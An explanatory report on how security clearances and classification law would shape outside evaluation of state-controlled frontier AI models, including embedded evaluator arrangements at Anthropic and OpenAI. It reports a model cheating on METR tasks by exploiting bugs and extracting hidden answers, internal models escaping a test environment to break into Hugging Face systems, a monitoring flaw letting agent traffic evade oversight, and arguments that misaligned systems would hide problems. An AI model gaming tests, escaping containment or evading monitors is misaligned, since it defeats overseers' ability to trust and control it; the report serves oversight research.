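# Security clearances and outside evaluation of state-controlled AI models

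## Outside evaluators, their access today, and what state control could change

Outside evaluators test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems of their day. They are people or organisations that belong neither to the company that built the model nor to a government that controls it. They look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and for misalignment, which is behaviour that runs against what the developer intended. They currently work by agreement with the private companies that develop the models. A government that took control of a model could also classify it as an official secret. Evaluators would then need a security clearance, which is an official finding, after a background investigation, that a person is fit to receive classified information up to a stated level. Most of the law and evidence on this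 is American because American companies build the strongest models.

A model is state-controlled when a government directs its development, use or release through ownership, contract or legal order. A government can control a model without making it secret. In June 2026, the United States forced two models off the market without classifying either.

### Who the evaluators are

The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and, more recently, reviews how developers manage risk. Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, where a model covertly works against its developer while appearing to cooperate. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies behaviours such as deception and builds tools for reading the long records that AI agents produce. Goodfire is a company that works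 on interpretability, which means trying to understand what a model is computing by examining its internal activity. University groups mostly study released models, either through the interface available to any customer or by downloading those that developers have published.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. Much of the argument since has been about whether evaluators may also look for things nobody has made a claim about.

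METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of ordinary outside evaluation. Before releasing the model, OpenAI gave METR access to the finished version through an API, an interface for sending a model requests over the internet. It also provided a "railfree" version without the usual restrictions, the model's raw chain of thought (the working text it writes before answering) and written answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's performance on a standard suite of software tasks, but found that it cheated, by exploiting bugs and breaking task rules, more often than any public model METR had run on the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The final score therefore depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications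 and legal staff had to approve the write-up because the company had shared sensitive information.

### From black-box to embedded access

Evaluators classify access by how much of the model they can reach. With black-box access, they send inputs and read outputs, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, for instance the scores the model assigns to each candidate for the next word. White-box access includes the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations (the intermediate values the model computes while handling a request). Evaluators with this access can retrain the model to see what it does without its safeguards, or search the activations for something that doesn't show in the output. Some tests don't fit neatly into one category. The Sol test went somewhat past black-box testing because METR could read the chain of thought, but METR could not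 see the weights or activations.

Even complete white-box access to a model doesn't let evaluators examine the company developing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version shortly before release is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. Many risks depend on the developer's own monitoring and procedures. Models can also often tell when they are being tested. A well-known example of harm before release is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which internal OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Testing the finished product could not have caught this, because the incident happened well before the product was finished.

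An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with nearly the access of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first case, in which a METR staff member spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The evaluator found several problems, including a flaw that let a change to a single environment variable, a software setting, cause the system to misclassify agent traffic and make that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR called this "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester with only API access would probably not have found it.

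The second case, the Hugging Face investigation, shows that working on site does not guarantee that evaluators will see enough. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They could not query the model involved or directly access the infrastructure data, and the records were so large that they had to use often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

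Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk work, or as senior alignment researchers. They also argue that testing on site is more secure, which is directly relevant to state control. Remote testing of a model's internals means sending credentials over the internet, and a thief who obtained them might copy the weights. On site, a developer can supply the laptops, log what evaluators do and screen what they carry out. Some of the paper's precedents come from classified facilities. In American facilities accredited for sensitive compartmented information (intelligence material divided into separately controlled compartments), visitors hand over their personal devices and cleared staff escort anyone without a clearance. Some practices in embedded evaluation are already borrowed from such facilities, which suggests that physical security is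 a fairly tractable part of testing a secret model. It is harder to decide who may come in and what they may say afterwards.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, whatever other developers did. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which tests for biological risk, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

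*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms in more detail. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It gave up any veto over publication but may require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

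Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a first look at how this sort of arrangement works in practice. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment it had the right to redact "any non-public information", which seems much wider than the narrow categories of October. A table showed readers which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so they know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely largely on METR's word for the central judgement.

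OpenAI moved more cautiously. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month the company published principles for assessors, which included time to fix problems before the findings are published, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, whose terms differ quite a lot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

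The longest outside engagement with a published length is Apollo Research's at OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six working within the company for four months. The team is to investigate whether training rewards a model for subverting its developer's controls, whether tests can draw out such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication terms. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines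 to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Transluce has the shortest term, six weeks from early December, and has described its conditions in unusual detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests with access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only. OpenAI approves each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It pays for computing and workspace but does not pay Transluce. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish anything about the internal-only models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

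METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model learns from rewards for its results). OpenAI says METR can set its own priorities within that run, with access to monitoring records and checkpoints, the saved stages of a model in training. METR had only a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, of the monitoring systems themselves. Goodfire will analyse model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, which seems fair based on the published description.

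Transluce states that its pilot does not amount to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on Apollo's pre-approved list approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

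These disputes provide a baseline for judging state control. Even with no government involved, outside evaluators already undergo vetting and work under redaction rights and limits on whom they may talk to. In nearly every agreement, they have kept the right to tell the public about these limits. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them an essential part of its pilot.

### The White House Accord

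So far the American government has mostly encouraged outside evaluation. In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord set no dates, but the White House published some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the same day.

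The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Still, the dates came out of a meeting with a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. Intelligence officials therefore already play a part in overseeing commercial AI safety.

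### How far a state could go

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that the American government would be running some form of national AI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would matter so much militarily that no government would leave it to a start-up, and that no start-up could protect it from foreign spies. He thought this could happen without outright nationalisation. The companies might work for the state much as defence contractors do, with the core researchers moved into a secure facility.

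Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis answered in *Soft Nationalization* that a single consolidated project was unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons. The industry had more than a trillion dollars of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, which made it unlike wartime nuclear research. They expected the government to leave the companies in private hands but adopt one policy after another as its security concerns grew, until it was hard to tell whether it was regulating the companies or controlling them.

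Under The Project, the whole model would probably become secret, and one authority would decide which evaluators got access. Under soft nationalisation, restrictions would vary more. A contract might make one version secret, a legal order might restrict who can use another, and a test's results might be secret while the product stayed on sale. Events in 2026 look more like the soft nationalisation Cheng and Katzke forecast, although Aschenbrenner's dates for The Project have not yet passed.

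The most forceful government intervention so far came on Friday 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reported that the directive applied inside the United States as well as abroad and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company complied but disputed the rationale. *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (Reuters, 2026) added that the government gave no specific details of its national security concern. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) said that officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards.

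Anthropic's response went further than the order's wording. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the company disabled both models for all customers, so a ban on foreigners also cut off Americans. Read literally, the order's nationality rule would have shut out a foreign researcher at any American testing group. While the suspension lasted, no university team could study either model as an ordinary customer. The government used trade law without any clearance process, and neither model was secret, as their names, maker and release date were public throughout.

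### Three cases of secrecy

How much classification would change depends on which of three things is secret. With *classified tests*, only the tests and their results are secret, and the model may be on general sale. With a *classified version*, one version of a model is secret and others are not. With a *classified model*, the whole model and its development are secret.

| Case | What someone without a clearance can still examine | Publicly known in late 2026? |
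|---|---|---|
| Classified tests | The model itself, but not the government's methods or findings | Yes |
| Classified version | The open versions, which may behave differently | Yes, in the sense of versions built for use on secret networks |
| Classified model | Nothing, unless officials release it | No |

Classified tests are the best established. In 2024 Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads, test a Claude model for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a classified setting. The secrecy made sense because a list of questions that separates harmless physics from bomb design is itself a guide to bomb design. Some rules are now secret as well as the test results. Under Executive Order 14409 of 2026, the level of cyber capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" is classified.

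Classified versions of AI models exist, at least in a loose sense. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies, and limited access to people who work in classified environments. It said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its others but refused less often when handling classified material, a difference in behaviour that a safety evaluator would want to check. It is less clear whether officials treat the weights as classified, or only the networks and the data that users enter, but an outsider without a clearance has no access in either case.

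There is probably no frontier model yet that is classified as a whole. None is publicly known, and although a government might well not announce one, training it would take enormous data centres and scarce specialists, which would be difficult to hide for long.

The closest current comparison to a classified model is an internal-only model, which a company has built and uses but has not released. Transluce will test at least one such model at OpenAI under a contract that bars it from publishing anything about the model. OpenAI could waive that restriction at any time, and Transluce was free to announce it before the work began. With a classified model, the government would decide whether to lift such a restriction and whether the evaluator could disclose it. It could also keep secret that any evaluator had been given access.

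## What the law requires before an outsider may see classified material

A government can require clearances for access to a model only if it has the power to classify the model, and American law gives the government no general power to make private information secret. Most official secrecy rests on the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which covers information that the US government owns, controls, or produces, or that others produce for it. The order does not cover a model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers, but state control can bring such a model under the order.

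The order has remained in force through three changes of president. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification, confirmed in its notice *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026) that the order still defines the rules.

### What the government can classify

To classify information, an official with written authority to do so must decide that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. Information is Confidential if disclosure would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The government must also own or control the information, which must fall into one of eight categories. For a frontier model, ownership or control is the condition that matters. The categories would be little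 obstacle, since they include cryptology, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and scientific and technological matters relating to national security.

The government owns any model it buys, and a special version it pays a developer to build is produced for the government. It is harder to determine whether a legal command to a private company gives the government "control" of a model. The Obama administration's order doesn't define the term, but earlier rules defined it as the authority of the agency that originates information to regulate access to it. By that definition, the June 2026 export directive did not make Fable 5 or Mythos 5 classifiable, because officials regulated access to the models but Anthropic had originated them. A government could adopt a broader reading. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer would probably have to challenge that reading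 on constitutional grounds.

The government can classify its tests of a model without controlling the model itself. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that a June order encourages developers to give the government, and some operators of critical infrastructure, access to advanced models 30 days before release. This access doesn't make the models government property, but the government can classify what its officials write about them, because that writing is its own product.

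An outside evaluator with a government contract or grant could also lose control of its own findings. If it believes that information it has produced needs to be classified, it must protect the information and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. An evaluator with no government ties has no such duty under the order.

The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. They may not use secrecy to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must leave the information unclassified.

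These limits still leave officials room to classify an evaluator's findings. If an evaluator found that a state-run model had deceived its operators, the finding would embarrass the agency, but it would also describe a vulnerability in a government system, and an official could classify it for that reason alone. An outsider who suspected that the real motive was to avoid embarrassment would struggle to prove it. The phrase "clearly related to the national security" leaves similar room. Research on how a language model represents deception looks like basic science, but an official could argue that the phrase covers it if the model runs cyber operations.

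People who already hold classified information can challenge its classification, and agencies may not punish them for doing so. They can appeal to an interagency panel whose rulings bind the whole government unless the president overturns them. That panel also hears appeals from members of the public who want documents declassified. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) counted more than 1,200 cases waiting, over half of which had reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline.

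Information normally stays classified for ten years if the classifying official cannot name an earlier date for declassification, and it can stay classified for 25. OpenAI's GPT-2 was less than eight years old in December 2026, so a finding classified for the default ten years could stay secret until well after everyone had stopped using the model it describes.

### Restricted Data, which can be secret whoever produced it

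The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs Restricted Data, regardless of who owns it. Congress created this category in 1946. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on using that material to produce energy, except data the government has released or moved to another category.

In 1979, the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from publishing an article by Howard Morland on the hydrogen bomb. In a brief quoted in the New York Law Journal, government lawyers argued that parts of the article were secret even if they were Morland's original work, under a concept "known as 'classified at birth'". A judge blocked publication. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no appeal court ruled on the theory.

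Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must personally make, in writing, any decision that privately generated information is Restricted Data. The department must then announce that it has made a decision, but need not give details. Officials presume that new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret until they rule on it.

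If an outside evaluator testing an ordinary commercial model received a detailed, workable warhead design, that answer might be Restricted Data even though the model was on public sale. Classifying a general-purpose model's weights as Restricted Data would be hard to justify, because the regulations presume that mathematics, engineering and other basic science are unclassified. The case would be stronger for a model trained on secret weapons data. Congress has created no equivalent category for AI, so the government cannot treat a privately built model as secret from birth merely because it is powerful. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of National Security Information* explains that a narrower law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, lets the government make a private patent application secret.

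Like Order 13526, the nuclear rules bar officials from using them to hide error or embarrassment. They also bar officials from withholding information that bears solely on public or worker health and safety. Order 13526 has no matching clause that an evaluator could cite if they thought a classified AI model endangered the public.

These regulations were in force in July 2026, but a rule that the Department of Energy (2026) issued in May would make them expire after five years unless the department extends them. The rule was due to take effect on 13 July if nobody filed significant objections. The Act itself would stay in force even if the regulations expired.

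### Clearing the organisation

Before an evaluator such as METR can see a model that officials have classified, it needs a facility clearance, an official finding that the organisation itself, as distinct from its staff, may receive classified information. The industrial security rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (32 CFR part 117) set the conditions. Their section *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in its text of July 2026, bars organisations from applying for themselves. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor them, and there must be a legitimate government need for their access.

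The developer of a classified model would normally hold a facility clearance, so it could sponsor its own evaluator. That might be quick, but the company would then help choose who tests its model. If an agency sponsors the evaluator instead, the government makes the choice, and it may be the model's main user. An evaluator that neither the developer nor an agency will sponsor cannot get access.

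The organisation must exist under American law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful conduct. A testing group organised only in Britain could not qualify. The senior manager must obtain a personal clearance, as must two other officials, one responsible for security and the other for detecting insider threats. Those two must also be employees and US citizens. This is an administrative burden for a nonprofit of a few dozen people, though small defence suppliers manage it. The rules also forbid a cleared organisation to advertise its clearance, so it cannot cite the clearance as evidence of its credibility.

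An agency can ask for a limited clearance covering a single, narrowly defined contract or circumstance. The agency must explain the compelling need and accept the risk in writing, and the clearance ends when the need does. A limited clearance seems to suit a one-off model evaluation better than a full clearance, but the evaluator cannot reuse it for the next model.

### Foreign ownership, control or influence

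The security agency handling the case also checks whether the organisation is under foreign ownership, control or influence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, this means that a foreign interest has the power to direct the organisation's management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The applicant fills in a disclosure form, and officials then weigh factors such as the size and source of any foreign stake, the sensitivity of the material, and the foreign country's record of spying on the United States.

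Although nonprofits have no shareholders, they can come under foreign influence through their donors, board members and clients. An evaluator that depended on a foreign foundation, or did much of its work for a foreign government, could expect questions about this. Possible remedies include reducing foreign income, ending contracts, separating the classified team from the rest of the organisation, and showing that the organisation could survive without the foreign money.

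A company with foreign shareholders needs stronger measures. A board resolution may be enough if the foreign owner has too few votes to put anyone on the board. If the owner effectively controls the company, the owner may have to transfer its voting rights to cleared, government-approved American citizens. The owner can instead keep minority representation on the board under a special security agreement, but access to the most sensitive categories, including Top Secret and special access material, then generally requires a separate finding that access serves the national interest. An evaluation company with overseas venture investors might accept these measures for steady government work, but a single test may not justify restructuring the company.

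Another part of the Code of Federal Regulations allows the Department of Homeland Security to sponsor some American organisations under foreign influence through a program for critical infrastructure. The program might help a power company that needs to see test results, but AI evaluators are not an obvious fit.

### Clearing the person

Each evaluator at a cleared organisation must still undergo a personal investigation. The Code of Federal Regulations requires contractors to request as few clearances as the work needs, and forbids them to build up "a cache of cleared employees". An organisation that expected the government to take over a model next year could not clear its staff now unless it already had classified work that required the clearances.

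The applicant completes a long questionnaire, the SF 86, and gives fingerprints. Investigators check records and may interview the applicant and people who know them, and some agencies require a polygraph. Top Secret clearance and access to intelligence compartments require a deeper investigation than access up to Secret. Officials then judge the results against common guidelines on matters including foreign ties, debts, drug use, criminal conduct and misuse of computers. A researcher who has close relatives in China, or who has used cannabis where state law allows it, is not automatically barred but will have more to explain.

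Officials can grant temporary access, normally for up to a year, if nothing adverse has turned up. Agencies must also generally accept a clearance granted by another agency, so a former intelligence analyst who joined METR could get access sooner. Even so, an investigation can take months, which may be longer than a model's whole testing period.

Individuals sometimes do not need the facility clearance. An agency can hire a professor as its own consultant and handle the clearance without involving the university. A cleared developer can also take on a consultant, whom the rules treat as the developer's employee for security purposes. The consultant may see classified material only on the developer's premises or on authorised visits. This arrangement resembles the embedded evaluation of 2026, except that the evaluator would answer to the developer on security.

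An outsider must sign a nondisclosure agreement with the US government before seeing any classified material. The agreement also subjects the signer's later writing to official review. According to the Congressional Research Service, leaking national defence information can be a crime under the Espionage Act, with a prison sentence of up to ten years under one of its main sections. By comparison, METR signed an ordinary commercial nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and a breach would most likely have led to a civil dispute.

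### Need-to-know

A clearance makes someone eligible for classified information but does not entitle them to any of it. Under the Obama administration's order, someone in the executive branch must also determine that the person has a need-to-know, meaning that they require specific information "in order to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function".

This sentence is probably the most important in the order for outside evaluators, because checking a model so that the public can judge it is not a governmental function, however useful it may be. Testing becomes a governmental function only when an agency adopts it, and the agency can then define the task narrowly. An evaluator hired to measure a model's skill at hacking might have no need-to-know for the training records that would show whether the model had learned to hide that skill. To give an evaluator the employee-level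 access that Charnock and colleagues recommend, an official would have to approve each part of that access separately or define the task very broadly.

The rules have exceptions, but none was designed for safety testing. Agencies may waive the need-to-know requirement for historians, former presidents and vice presidents, and some former senior officials. A president could add safety evaluators to that list by amending the executive order, without asking Congress. In an emergency, an agency head may also disclose classified information to people without a clearance when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. If operators lost control of a classified model, officials could use this power to bring in an uncleared expert, but they would have to disclose as little as possible.

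### The room and the computers

Organisations need separate approval to keep classified material on their own premises. An evaluator with a facility clearance but no storage approval can work at an agency's or developer's site instead, which would probably be the sensible choice for AI testing.

Compartmented intelligence must be handled in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that officials have accredited as secure against eavesdropping and intrusion. Special access programs have their own rooms. Computers also need authorisation before they may process classified data, and classified networks are separate from the public internet.

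Security staff must approve software before it enters a classified network, but testing software usually consists of many open-source packages, which evaluators update constantly and often rewrite in the middle of a test. White-box work on a frontier model also needs a large cluster of AI chips, which would have to be authorised to hold the weights. A small evaluator could hardly build such a cluster, so it would have to use the developer's or the government's machines and rely on their owner for the logs.

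### Compartments and special access programs

A Top Secret clearance doesn't give access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is divided into compartments to protect intelligence sources and methods. A person must also meet the standards for SCI, be approved for each compartment, and attend a briefing on its rules. "Top Secret/SCI" in a job advertisement usually refers only to eligibility for compartments. A model trained on intercepted communications could be in one compartment and its cyber tools in another, so an evaluator might be able to test the model without learning that the tools existed.

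Special access programs apply the same idea beyond intelligence, with stricter controls than the classification level normally requires. Under the Obama administration's order, only six officials or their principal deputies can create one, unless the president authorises someone else. The six are the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The Secretary of Commerce is not among them, though the Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main federal body for testing frontier models. If another department put a model into a special access program, CAISI's staff would need that department's permission to access it.

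The official must find that the information is exceptionally threatened or vulnerable and that the normal rules won't protect it. The number of people with access should be "reasonably small". A model's weights or training methods would fit this description quite well, though a model that thousands of officials used every day would fit it badly.

Each program keeps a list of approved people. Someone normally nominates a candidate and explains what they would contribute, and an official authorised by the program then decides whether to grant access. Defense Department programs come in three kinds, which differ in how much the government acknowledges about them and how much it tells Congress.

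| Kind of program | What the government admits in public | What Congress learns |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | That the program exists, though most details stay secret | The defence committees receive notice before it starts |
| Unacknowledged | Nothing | The defence committees receive notice in secret |
| Waived | Nothing | The Secretary can confine reported details to the committees' senior members |

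Under 10 U.S.C. 119, the Defense Department may not start a special access program until 30 days after it notifies the defence committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers of Congress and their defence subcommittees. If the Secretary of Defense decides that including certain information in a report would harm national security, the Secretary may limit it to the chair and ranking minority member of each panel, about a dozen legislators at most. This power covers reports but not the 30-day notice, so on a plain reading all the committees should at least know that a "waived" program, one whose details are withheld this way, exists.

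Part of this oversight lapsed at the end of 2021, when the annual reports on existing and new programs stopped being compulsory, according to an editorial note in the Code. The 30-day notice is still required, and the committees must still be told 14 days before anything about a program is declassified, except in unusual circumstances. The U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* separately bars the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from limiting the committees' access to classified programs within the committees' jurisdiction. This is in tension with the power to withhold details, and legislators and the Pentagon could well disagree about which prevails.

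The same provision governs a lighter form of control for secrets that need a strict list of readers but not a full special access program. The Defense Department must normally give 30 days' notice here too. If waiting would cause exceptionally grave damage, it can start at once and tell the committees within ten days. The department might use this exception to quickly restrict access to a newly discovered model capability.

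Different rules apply when another part of government controls the model. Several civilian departments report to their own oversight committees. For federal bodies that no other reporting law covers, the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* forbids spending on such a program until the body's head has briefed the party leaders of both chambers. Legislators who are briefed could press for outside testing, but they can't test a model themselves, and the law doesn't require them to bring in anyone who can.

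### People who are not US citizens

Almost all of these requirements are written for American citizens. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, contractors must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require access to classified material. Permanent residents count as non-citizens, even after decades in the country.

The exception is a limited access authorization, which officials may grant in the "rare circumstances" where a non-citizen has unusual expertise that a particular government contract urgently needs, and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve it. Some AI researchers might well meet the expertise requirement, since few people are good at finding deception in a model's activations.

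The limits on the authorization would still exclude non-citizens from much of the work. It does not cover Top Secret information, Restricted Data, intelligence information, communications security material, or anything the government has not cleared for release to the person's country. Non-citizens also cannot receive temporary access while they wait. A Canadian specialist might therefore test a Secret version of a model for a specific contract, but not one that officials had classified as Top Secret or trained on intelligence reports.

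Classified material may also carry markings that restrict access by nationality. NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", bars non-citizens from the material unless the agency that originated it agrees. REL TO, the alternative marking, lists the countries that may receive it, often Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. A single NOFORN document in a test environment may keep a team that includes non-citizens out of the whole system.

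If officials had also classified Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, lifting the export ban would not have restored foreign researchers' access, because the clearance rules would still have applied.

American agencies can share classified information with foreign governments by a separate route, under American law and agreements between the two countries. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, could therefore receive access that a private evaluator in London could not. The American agency that originated the information would still control what the institute saw and passed on.

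### Britain and China

Britain also requires a sponsor, so people cannot apply for clearance themselves. Security Check is the usual clearance for regular access to SECRET material. Developed Vetting, which includes a long personal interview, is for regular access to TOP SECRET material. Companies that hold sensitive material on their premises need a facility clearance. Access to the most sensitive intelligence is further restricted by compartment.

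For AI evaluators, the biggest difference is that Britain has no general rule that only citizens can be cleared, though it reserves some posts for them. Vetting officers usually look for about five years of residence for Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, so that they have a history to examine. A German researcher who had lived in London for six years might get routine access to SECRET material, whereas an American contractor would have to argue for a rare exception to get a non-citizen similar access. Government policy sets British classification levels, but the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials and government contractors to make damaging disclosures.

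China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, last revised with effect from May 2024, covers matters that bear on national security and interests and that the authorities restrict to a limited group for a limited time. The subjects it lists include science and technology. The definition applies whether or not the state owns or controls the information, so the Chinese government would not have to take over a company such as DeepSeek before declaring its work secret. Information can normally be kept secret for up to 30, 20 or 10 years, depending on which of the three levels of secrecy it is assigned.

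Organisations that do certain kinds of secret work need an official secrecy qualification, and their staff undergo review before taking sensitive posts. These staff need permission to travel abroad and, for a period after leaving, face restrictions on where they can work. The 2024 revision also added "work secrets", official information that is not a state secret but could do harm if leaked. Officials could therefore restrict an evaluator's findings about a government model even if they had not classified the model.

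## The view that secrecy would leave too few people checking the models

The clearance rules would let some outside evaluators test a classified model, but perhaps so few that independent evaluation would end in practice. The best-known argument for this view is Daniel Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, from April 2025. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit AI forecasting group that published the piece. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

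Kokotajlo was writing about a company that hides its best systems with the White House's knowledge, and he doesn't discuss classification. But classification would make that situation easier to bring about, because it adds criminal penalties to secrecy that otherwise rests on contracts. Applied to a classified model, his argument has five premises:

1. The developers would hide the system for months while using it to build more powerful ones.
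2. A few dozen people would have to work out whether those systems were aligned, and a similarly small group of company leaders and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously.
3. The White House would bring in few outside experts, because each one might leak.
4. Such a small group would probably miss a serious misalignment.
5. Some misaligned systems would try to stop people from noticing and fixing the problem, so a single miss could be catastrophic.

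Kokotajlo concludes that the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is aligned. The odds he gives in a footnote for different kinds of misalignment are not very reliable, because they add up to 95% and include two types missing from his list. He also argues that secrecy would be dangerous even if the system were aligned, because the small group in charge could use the system to take power.

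### How few people, and for how long

Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first existed. By mid-2026 they were certainly holding some models back. The blog post *Model access for third parties* (July 2026) reported that in late June the most powerful internal models were not for sale, and that almost no outside safety researchers could use them. A few outsiders did get access, including METR, which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all allowed to use their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

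Commercial pressure works against a long period of secrecy. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred or so companies a government will allow. That pressure would largely disappear if the government itself paid for the model.

The figure of "a few dozen" is a guess, and Kokotajlo's only examples are two safety teams at OpenAI, one of which no longer exists. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, so a few dozen would be roughly one in fifteen. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, but its managers divided the work so strictly that most of them did not know they were helping to build atomic bombs. A classified AI project could likewise hire hundreds of safety staff but give only a few dozen enough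 access to judge the whole system.

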